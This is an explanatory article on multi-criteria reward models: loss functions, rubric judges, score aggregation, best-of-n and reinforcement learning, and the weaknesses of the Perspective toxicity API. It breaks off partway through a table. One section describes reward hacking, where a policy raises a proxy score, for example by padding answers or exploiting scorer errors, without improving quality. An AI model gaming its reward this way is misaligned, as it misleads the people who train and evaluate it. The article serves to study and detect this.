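# Reward models that score generated outputs on several criteria, such as clarity, appropriateness and toxicity

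## What a multi-criteria reward model is and how it is used

A reward model is trained to rate the outputs of a generative model, such as a chatbot's answer, a picture, or a clip of video or sound. It takes a prompt and the output generated for that prompt, and returns one or more numbers that rate the output. Developers use these numbers to choose between outputs, or to train the generative model to produce more of what scores well. Researchers call the generative model being trained the policy. A multi-criteria reward model returns a separate number for each of several named qualities, or criteria, such as clarity, appropriateness and toxicity.

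Teams use such a scorer mostly because of cost. Most people can tell a clear answer from a muddled one, but nobody can write a formula for clarity, and no team can pay people to read everything a policy produces over a training run. The team therefore buys a limited number of human judgements, trains a model to imitate them, and uses the model to score the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models this way, as proxies for human preferences, and notes that some teams now get part of their labels from a language model because human annotation is expensive.

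### From human ratings to scores

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, is an example of the human ratings from which a multi-criteria reward model learns to score. The final set has 10,681 prompts with two answers to each, most of them written by language models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, the team brought in two more annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed best. Overall, the team discarded about half of all annotations.

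Even after that much cleaning, people agreed far more on some criteria than on others. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, reached 0.79 for helpfulness in the released data but stayed at about 0.43 for coherence and complexity. The helpfulness figure is high partly because the team dropped answers on which the helpfulness ratings still disagreed. A reward model trained on this data therefore has noisier labels for coherence than for helpfulness.

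Some criteria also overlap. Correctness and helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.94, so a model that predicts both is measuring nearly the same quality twice. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06, so it is a separate quality. These correlations are worth checking before reading much into the number of criteria a reward model reports.

To build a scorer from the ratings, Wang and colleagues added one linear layer on top of a large language model. The language model reads the prompt and the answer and condenses them into a long vector of numbers at the last token, which marks the end of the answer. The linear layer converts that vector into five scores, one per criterion. Training then adjusts both the layer and the language model until the scores are close to people's ratings. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, determines how closeness is measured, and two losses are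 most common.

### Bradley–Terry loss and attribute regression

The more common loss needs only comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, derives the loss from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each answer a positive strength $p$, and suppose that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, and the probability becomes

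$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts a 50% preference, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

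If the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The loss is also steeper for the misordered pair (a slope of 0.73 against 0.27), so training adjusts the model mostly in response to pairs it ranks wrongly, and very little in response to pairs it already separates by a wide margin.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Wang and colleagues point out that adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley–Terry score leaves the loss unchanged. Scores of 4.2 for one prompt and 3.1 for another therefore don't show which answer is better, and a rule such as "reject anything above 2 for toxicity" has no stable meaning. The comparison also records which answer won but not why. A team can address this by asking for a separate comparison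 on each criterion, but that requires more labels.

Attribute regression uses the ratings themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, set the two losses side by side and write this one as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert R(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $R(x,y)$ the list of predicted scores and $\mathbf{r}$ the list of human ratings. Suppose people rated an answer 4 for clarity, 3 for appropriateness and 0 for toxicity, and the model predicted 3, 3 and 2. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, which add up to a loss of 5. The squaring makes one two-point miss as costly as four one-point misses. The scores now sit on the annotators' own scale, so a 2 for toxicity means roughly the same thing for every prompt.

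Wang and colleagues also argue that separate ratings help keep a reward model from confusing length with helpfulness. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on which answer won may learn to reward length. A model that must also predict verbosity can separate the two. Their best model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the top result in June 2024. RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The choice of loss doesn't fully explain that score. The same 70-billion-parameter base model scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and only 66.1% after training on its predecessor HelpSteer, which has the same five criteria but one annotator per answer and weaker answers to rate. Careful labels seem to matter at least as much as the choice of loss, but regression needs ratings on many criteria, which Zhang and colleagues observe are harder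 to collect than simple comparisons. They also observe that models trained on these ratings often score less accurately as a result.

### Rubrics and judges

It is also possible to skip the special training and give the job to an existing language model. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria against which to check an output, and a judge is the language model that decides whether the output meets each one (some papers call it a verifier). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give every prompt its own rubric and compute the reward as

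$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if it doesn't. In their experiments an essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Take an invented rubric for a parent's question about giving aspirin to a feverish child. The answer must warn against aspirin (essential), should name a safer drug (important) and might stay under 150 words (optional). A short answer that gives the warning and names no alternative earns (1.0 + 0.3)/2.0, or 0.65.

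Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing weights by hand but gives no separate verdict on each criterion. Rubrics also differ in how they treat faults, though the arithmetic is much the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an undesirable property a negative weight and awards the points when the judge finds the property absent, whereas Gunjal and colleagues phrase the criterion positively ("avoids misinformation").

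A rubric is easy to read and change, since a developer can edit a line of text instead of collecting new ratings. Its weak point is its reliance on the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) states that this kind of training assumes a higher reward from the judge reflects better fulfilment of the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces this reliance by using a program to check the criteria that have a definite answer, such as a time or a list, so the judge handles only those that need some understanding of language.

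### Several scores, one total

Most uses of a reward model require a single number per output. The rule that combines several criterion scores into that number is called the aggregation, and the simplest such rule is an average.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a neighbour who keeps parking across the drive, and the chatbot suggests: "Tell him he's a selfish idiot and the tow truck comes at noon." The reply is perfectly clear. It addresses the question, more or less. It also insults the neighbour. Say the reward model gives it 0.9 for clarity, 0.7 for appropriateness and 0.8 for toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. High toxicity is bad, so the developer flips that score to 0.2 before averaging, and the total is 0.6. Here it is next to two other possible replies:

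| Reply | Clarity | Appropriateness | Freedom from toxicity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but insulting | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Polite but impossible to follow | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mediocre on every count | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Neither a reader nor a training algorithm can tell the insult from the muddled output using only the last column. Under this average, increasing clarity from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the reward as much as cutting toxicity by 0.1. If the first change is easier to learn, the policy will drift towards making insults clearer instead of less toxic. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of rubrics in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, where different patterns of met and failed criteria can add up to the same reward. Better rules include weights set for each prompt by a small gating network, or a hard limit on toxicity.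 Any rule that produces a single number still discards information, which is a good reason to log the separate scores even when training uses only the total.

### Filtering, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Zhong and colleagues group the uses of a reward model by stage: selecting training data, training the policy, and choosing among the policy's outputs once it is in use.

Choosing training data is the gentlest of these uses. A team generates many answers, scores them, and fine-tunes the policy on the best ones. It can also use the scores to build pairs of good and bad answers for a method that learns from pairs. Only filtering can work without a total score, because a team can set a separate threshold for each criterion, such as clarity above 3 and toxicity below 1. These thresholds require scores that come from regression and so have a fixed scale.

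Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest scorer. Larger $n$ means a harder search, and researchers measure how far the search has moved from the policy's ordinary behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. For each selected answer, take the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the new procedure than under plain sampling, then average over selected answers. The usual formula for best-of-n is

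$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Let $u$ be the fraction of all possible answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of $n$ answers, the density is $n u^{n-1}$, which is therefore also the ratio of new to old probability. Over best-of-$n$ answers, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

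With $n = 2$ the distance is 0.19, with $n = 16$ it is 1.8, and with $n = 405$ it is $6.00 - 1.00$, or about 5. Zhang and colleagues used 1 to 405 samples in their experiments. At a distance of 5, a selected answer is, in the geometric average, about 150 times more likely than under plain sampling. Getting from 5 to 10 takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, so best-of-n needs a lot of compute well before it moves very far from plain sampling.

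The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the reward prefers 1. Even if selection always returns 1, the distance is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula matches the actual distance when the same answer rarely appears twice among the $n$ samples, which is usually true of long written answers but not of one-word answers.

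Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The standard objective includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

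Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The ideal solution, which Beirami and colleagues restate, multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. With $\lambda = 1$, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds relative to it by about 2.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty therefore limits how much a point of reward raises an answer's relative probability without ruling any answer out, and a point given by mistake has the same effect as one given for real quality.

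Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most associated with this objective, limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and shifts the policy towards the answers that score above the group's average. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and a rubric as the reward.

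### When the score rises and the quality falls

A policy trains on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want. Reward hacking is raising that score without improving the quality, as when a policy pads its answers because the scorer has learned to give longer answers higher scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) has one chapter on reward hacking in language models and another on reward hacking in multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), visual generators and agents.

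To detect reward hacking, a team needs a measurement that was not used in training. A reference score, which many papers call the gold score, is a stronger or independent score used only to check the proxy. For a rubric, it can come from a different judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.4-mini grades new answers from the policy before and after training to check how much the result depends on the original judge.

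The standard form of the test comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference in place of human annotators, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimised against the proxies. The reference score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the reference score fits $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$.

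If the proxy score were the true quality plus well-behaved random noise, harder selection would pick up some noise along with the quality, so the reference score would rise less than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the proxy's error must be something worse than simple noise. They also found that the KL penalty did little more than stop the run earlier, since at any given distance from the starting point, the reference score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

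Training a proxy on more labels helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter reference model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best reference score that a proxy could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Plain $\log M$ fits nearly as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but under either fit, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of comparisons. In both studies a model supplied the labels as well as the reference score, so it is not yet known how closely human judgement follows the same curves. The reference model can also have flaws, and a policy that exploited a flaw shared by the proxy and the reference model would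 pass the test.

A scorer can rate outputs inaccurately because of two different problems, distribution shift and adversarial optimisation. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a scorer was trained on and the data it has to score. A reward model trained on English small talk and then applied to legal questions in Portuguese is under distribution shift, even if nobody is optimising anything. Adversarial optimisation is any search that finds outputs the scorer overrates. The search can be deliberate, as when someone looks for a phrase that fools a toxicity filter, or it can be a by-product of ordinary training, since best-of-n and PPO both favour high-scoring outputs whether or not the scores are accurate.

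One way to distinguish distribution shift from adversarial search is to imagine replacing the reward model. The Portuguese legal questions would stay the same, but the search would produce different outputs, because it selects them for the errors of one particular scorer. Under distribution shift, a scorer may rate some answers too high and others too low, and these errors can partly cancel across many answers. They don't cancel in a search for high scores, which keeps the overrated answers and drops the underrated ones.

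Optimisation and distribution shift often occur together, because optimising a policy pushes it towards outputs unlike any in the scorer's training data. Zhang and colleagues combined the two deliberately by running PPO and best-of-n on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training set. When the reference score drops in such a run, a team can't tell which of the two caused the drop unless it also runs the same search on prompts like those in the training set.

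## Toxicity: the Perspective API as a scorer

The Perspective API is a free web service that rates how toxic a short text is. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and large publishers used it to moderate their comment sections. A user sends a text and gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of six criteria, which are toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and profanity. Researchers soon applied it to language models to filter training data, steer generation and grade the results. In those roles it works as a reward model, except that it scores an output without the prompt.

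Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, traced this spread by reviewing 241 papers. Of these, 83 test Perspective itself as a baseline classifier and 18 critique it. The other 140 use its scores as measurements, so any error in the scorer can carry over into their findings. Within that group, 50 papers study online discussion, 29 filter training data and 61 evaluate language models.

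### Two versions of toxicity

Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia. Crowd workers labelled online comments according to a written scheme, and Jigsaw trained classifiers to predict the labels. The service eventually covered 18 languages and used 38 million training records. Jigsaw published part of the labelling scheme but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, did not document who the workers were or where the comments came from.

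Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and that is likely to make people leave the discussion. The labelling scheme required only one of these two conditions. Suppose someone on a gardening forum writes, "Only an idiot prunes roses in July, Dave. See you Saturday." The comment is rude but probably won't make Dave or anyone else leave, so it doesn't meet the definition. The labelling scheme still counts it as toxic, and the classifier learns from that label.

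The labelling rule can make the toxic class much larger than the definition would. If 10 of 100 comments are rude, 6 would drive people away, and 4 fit both descriptions, 4 comments are toxic under the definition and 12 under the labelling rule.

The claim that toxic posts make people leave is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds and found that those people then spent less time there. Toxic posts may repel some readers and hold the attention of others.

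Jigsaw also gave each of the six criteria a one-sentence definition but did not explain how the criteria relate to one another. They seem to overlap heavily. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023), which scored tweets about British politics, reports that the toxicity score correlates highly with the others and uses it alone. Most later work also uses only the toxicity score.

### What a score of 0.8 means

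Jigsaw's documentation says the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats this interpretation. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) also treat the score as a probability in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, and note that Jigsaw adjusts the raw scores with isotonic regression, a method that fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues disagree, saying that the score doesn't correspond to how many people would object, how severe the comment is or how common such comments are, because Jigsaw normalises scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half not.

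Both accounts could be right about the adjustment, since a score can be accurate on balanced data and far too high elsewhere. Let $s$ be the score and $\pi$ the share of toxic comments in the collection that a researcher wants to study. If toxic comments look the same in both places and differ only in how common they are, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{1-P(\text{toxic})} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

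On balanced data the last factor is 1, and a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the comment is toxic. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score fall from 4 to about 0.21, or a 17% chance. A comment there would need a score of 0.95 to have an even chance of being toxic. Researchers usually apply a fixed cutoff such as 0.5 or 0.7 to every collection, and often don't report which one they used.

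Even a well-calibrated probability wouldn't measure how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. If training lowers a policy's average score from 0.9 to 0.6, its outputs have become less likely to count as toxic, but not necessarily less hurtful.

### Missing context and missing text

Perspective has no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. It gives "Get back in the kitchen" the same score whether a head chef is instructing an apprentice or a heckler is insulting a female politician. Scoring generated text has the same problem, because a chatbot's answer often makes sense only with the question. "Yes, all of them should" is harmless in reply to a question about whether children should wear cycle helmets, but not in reply to one about whether members of a minority should be deported.

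The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 English words. Hartmann and colleagues credit this finding to Talas and Hutchings and add that Jigsaw's documentation omits the limit. The limit doesn't affect most of the language-model experiments, which score continuations of 20 or 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). But chatbot answers are often longer than 501 characters, and if a team used Perspective as the reward for them, an insult past that point would not lower the reward.

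### How far the scores match people's judgement

One of the worst results is for tweets from members of the US Congress. Gervais, Dye and Chin, whose work Hartmann and colleagues summarise, compared Perspective scores on these tweets with human judgements of incivility. They measured agreement with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil) and recall (the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged). The highest F1 at any cutoff was 0.33, the same as for a scorer that flags a third of the uncivil tweets and is right about a third of the tweets it flags.

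The researchers who chose the tool are partly responsible for that failure. Political incivility isn't the same as toxicity, and a politician can accuse an opponent of treason without using a rude word. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found a similar weakness in broadcast news, where Perspective's scores correlated with human incivility ratings at 0.29 for whole transcripts and 0.51 for shorter segments. Perspective was better at recognizing civil speech than uncivil speech. Only one snippet from the civil and borderline news segments scored above 0.5, but some clearly uncivil snippets also got low scores.

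Other errors affect particular groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A classifier can learn this error if most of the training comments that contain "gay" are insults, because the word alone then predicts the label. Later work, reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective also flags too much African-American English and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. The scorer misses much implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and background knowledge instead of offensive words. It can therefore flag a community's own speech while missing hostile speech about that community.

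The scores also depend on language. In a test by Ghosh and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders can measure such gaps but can't trace them to a cause, because they don't know who labelled the data or what text the labellers saw.

These errors would become worse if the score were used as a reward. Training a policy to lower its Perspective score would push it to avoid mentioning gay people at all, and would do little to discourage politely worded stereotypes.

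### A scorer that changes without notice

RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, is a standard test of whether a language model produces toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and score its continuations with Perspective. The dataset also includes Perspective's scores for the prompts, so researchers can report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

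In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still did.

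Jigsaw had retrained the scorer, so the same sentences received different scores. Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The largest rises were mostly for obscenities in unusual spellings or compounds. The new scorer was probably better, but its scores weren't comparable with the old ones.

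Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old and adds new models over time. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place after its toxic share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Models in the middle of the table had such similar toxic shares that a small change in the scorer moved them many places.

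UDDIA, a recent detoxification method, shows the effect on a single paper. For each prompt, researchers record the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, then average over prompts. UDDIA's published figure was 33.2%, but rescoring the same continuations a few months later gave 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's changes to the API.

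Rescoring only the new outputs and keeping the old prompt labels causes a further error. The "toxic" group still includes the prompts about the football club and the IoT product, which lead to harmless continuations, so models look safer than they would with up-to-date labels.

The scorer changed while the text stayed the same, which is the reverse of ordinary distribution shift but makes comparing scores over time equally unreliable. If the API were updated during a training run, the reward would change partway through. Jigsaw offered no way to call an older version and said it couldn't announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all outputs together and keeping a fixed control set of texts to detect when scores have changed.

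### Steering text by Perspective scores

Saglam and Kalogerias used Perspective directly as an optimisation target. Their method, TIDE, leaves the language model's weights alone and searches over its input. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. TIDE adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates a continuation from each changed version, and gets a Perspective score for each continuation. It then estimates which direction raises toxicity:

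$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i.$$

$X$ is the prompt's embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ is the score of the resulting continuation, $U_i$ is a random change, $\mu$ sets its size, and $N$ is 8 or 16. TIDE moves the embeddings a short way in the opposite direction and repeats until the score falls below 0.5, for up to ten rounds. A limit on the angle between the new and original embeddings stops them from drifting too far, much as a KL penalty does for a policy. The changes were so small that the embeddings still decoded to the original words.

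The main test used 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three 20-token continuations per prompt. The toxicity figures below are the highest of the three scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so a rise usually means less fluent writing.

| Model | Perspective before | Perspective after | Prompts with any score above 0.5 | Perplexity | Detoxify after |
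|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 0.156 | 63.9% → 0.3% | 4.13 → 5.53 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 | 0.151 | 58.8% → 0.2% | 3.36 → 4.57 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 | 0.144 | 29.5% → 0.3% | 4.28 → 4.20 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 | 0.184 | 61.7% → 6.0% | 3.54 → 5.21 | 0.123 |

The fall in the share of scores above 0.5 is less impressive than it looks, because the search continues until the score drops below 0.5. Perplexity rose by a third to a half for three of the four models.

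Saglam and Kalogerias recognised that grading with the score they had optimised gave TIDE an advantage, so they also graded the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier from the company Unitary. The last column shows those results. They say the untouched models score about the same on Detoxify as on Perspective but give no figures, so the exact size of the fall on Detoxify is unknown.

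The TIDE paper gives Detoxify scores for a rival method, RAD, which uses a reward model to adjust the choice of each next token. At the RAD setting closest to TIDE in perplexity, TIDE scored lower on Detoxify for all four models. On GPT-2, however, TIDE's lead was 0.053 under Perspective (0.156 against RAD's 0.209) and only 0.007 under Detoxify (0.114 against 0.121). The lead was also smaller under Detoxify for Gemma and Llama, but slightly larger for Qwen. This is roughly what one would expect if part of TIDE's gain came from Perspective's particular errors, but it is only a hint, because the two classifiers may spread their scores differently.

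Another reason Detoxify is a weak reference score is that Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and probably many of the same labelling errors. Suppose each scorer's output is the true toxicity plus an error, and the two errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.7. If a search lowers the Perspective score by 0.4 purely by finding texts that Perspective underrates, a simple linear model predicts that the Detoxify score will fall by 0.28. The check would appear to confirm an improvement even though the text was as toxic as before.

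The Detoxify result makes it less likely that TIDE merely found a quirk of Perspective's network. But it can't show whether the model became less hostile or only stopped swearing, and Detoxify's documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Human ratings of the same continuations would help settle the question, as would a scorer trained on unrelated labels.

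### One standard for training and grading

The same dependence runs through much of the research on detoxifying language models. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated a well-known method called DExperts on the small model GPT-2. It uses two helper models, an expert tuned on non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset and an anti-expert tuned on toxic ones. At each step the method changes the probability of the next token to

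$$P \propto P_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}}{P_{\text{anti}}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = 1.5$. If the anti-expert finds a word four times as likely as the expert does, its weight falls by a factor of $4^{1.5}$, or 8.

Perspective then graded the output. Without the helpers, about 4.2% of continuations scored above 0.5. With them, none did on RealToxicityPrompts, and 1.5% did on ToxiGen, a set of prompts built around implicit hate. Surana and colleagues interpret the 1.5% as a weakness in DExperts. That figure may also understate the problem, because Perspective tends to miss implicit hate. Jigsaw's labels shaped both the steering and the grading, so a perfect score shows mainly that the output meets Jigsaw's standard.

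Filtering training data creates a longer version of this loop. Hartmann and colleagues list Google and DeepMind among the developers that have removed text flagged by Perspective before training a model, and say Cohere used a related pipeline. If the scorer wrongly flags African-American English, the filter removes it and the model learns less of it. Testing the finished model with Perspective won't reveal the missing dialect, because the test checks only for toxic output. A model that avoids the dialect altogether may even score better.

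### What Perspective is still good for

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their review concentrates on failures. They also report that Perspective did better than academic hate speech classifiers in real-world tests, though it still did badly. Perspective was free and answered in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and tests of the model's bias. That openness is one reason so many of its faults are known, and closed competitors may have just as many.

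Researchers who know Perspective's weaknesses in advance can also use it to check the results of another scorer. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) relied mainly on ratings from GPT-4.1, then repeated part of the analysis with Perspective scores for 234 parties in 26 countries. The results held for all but two predictors, both of which would be affected by Perspective's known faults, such as its low scores for toxic text in less widely used languages. As late as May 2026, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to score posts from the 2024 US election. It remains a reasonable tool for sorting large numbers of English comments or comparing two sets of texts scored on the same day. It is much less suitable as the only reward for a policy, since optimisation will lead the policy towards outputs that Perspective scores wrongly.

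### Closure and replacements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the Perspective API's last day of service. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

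After that date nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare a new scorer with the old one on the same texts. The archive doesn't include the outputs of future language models, so to keep using RealToxicityPrompts, researchers will have to choose another scorer and rescore every earlier model's outputs with it.

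Detoxify is the most obvious substitute, and some researchers switched early. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Perspective's definition of toxicity but scored with Detoxify, setting a cutoff of 0.82 based on hand-labelled posts. Anyone can download Detoxify and keep a fixed copy, which avoids the problem of silent retraining. However, it covers only seven languages and still uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

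OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen categories, but its default name always points to the latest model, so scores could again change without warning. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights whose input includes a written policy. A team can therefore define exactly what it means by toxic, much as it would in a rubric, but scores from teams with different policies aren't comparable. Hartmann and colleagues advise using downloadable models with fixed versions, publishing the full instructions given to any judge, and collecting human labels for new evaluations where possible.

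## Appropriateness and clarity: rewriting arguments to satisfy a classifier

A comment without insults can still spoil a discussion by being off topic, impossible to follow or plainly a joke. The Perspective API's six main scores don't cover these faults. In *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation*, Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues (2023) proposed a wider criterion, appropriateness, which they regard as the minimum quality an argument needs to be worth considering in a debate. A year later, some of the same researchers used an appropriateness scorer to train a language model and asked people to judge the results. The models in both studies are now old, but the studies' problems with labels and weights also apply to newer scorers.

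### What makes an argument inappropriate

Ziegenbein and colleagues began with 304 arguments that earlier researchers had rated on many qualities. All 43 arguments rated lowest for appropriateness were also rated lowest on at least one other rhetorical quality, such as clarity or credibility. Inappropriateness therefore looked like a collection of more specific faults, and the team defined it that way. They listed faults instead of virtues to restrict free speech as little as possible.

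The list has four groups. Toxic emotions covers emotions too strong for the issue and emotional tricks meant to win or derail the discussion. Missing commitment covers trolling and refusing to consider other views. Missing intelligibility covers unclear meaning, drifting off topic and claims that don't connect. The last group, other reasons, mostly covers spelling and grammar errors that make the text hard to read.

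Clarity and toxicity both count towards the judgement of appropriateness, although they are largely unrelated. The correlation between toxic emotions and unclear meaning is 0.01 (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no association). One argument in the corpus compares believing in evolution to solving a jigsaw puzzle by pouring out the pieces, which is unclear but not insulting. A low appropriateness score alone doesn't show whether an argument is unclear, like this one, or clear but vicious.

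### How far the annotators agreed

The corpus has 2,191 arguments on 1,154 issues, mostly from debate websites, with some question-and-answer posts and reviews. Ten people labelled a trial batch, and the team kept the three freelance annotators whose labels came closest to the experts'. These three labelled every argument as fully appropriate, partially inappropriate or fully inappropriate, and marked the faults they found.

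To measure agreement, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is how often two annotators disagree about the same argument, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled their labels among the arguments.

| Fault | Arguments that at least one annotator marked | All three gave the same answer | Alpha |
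|---|---|---|---|
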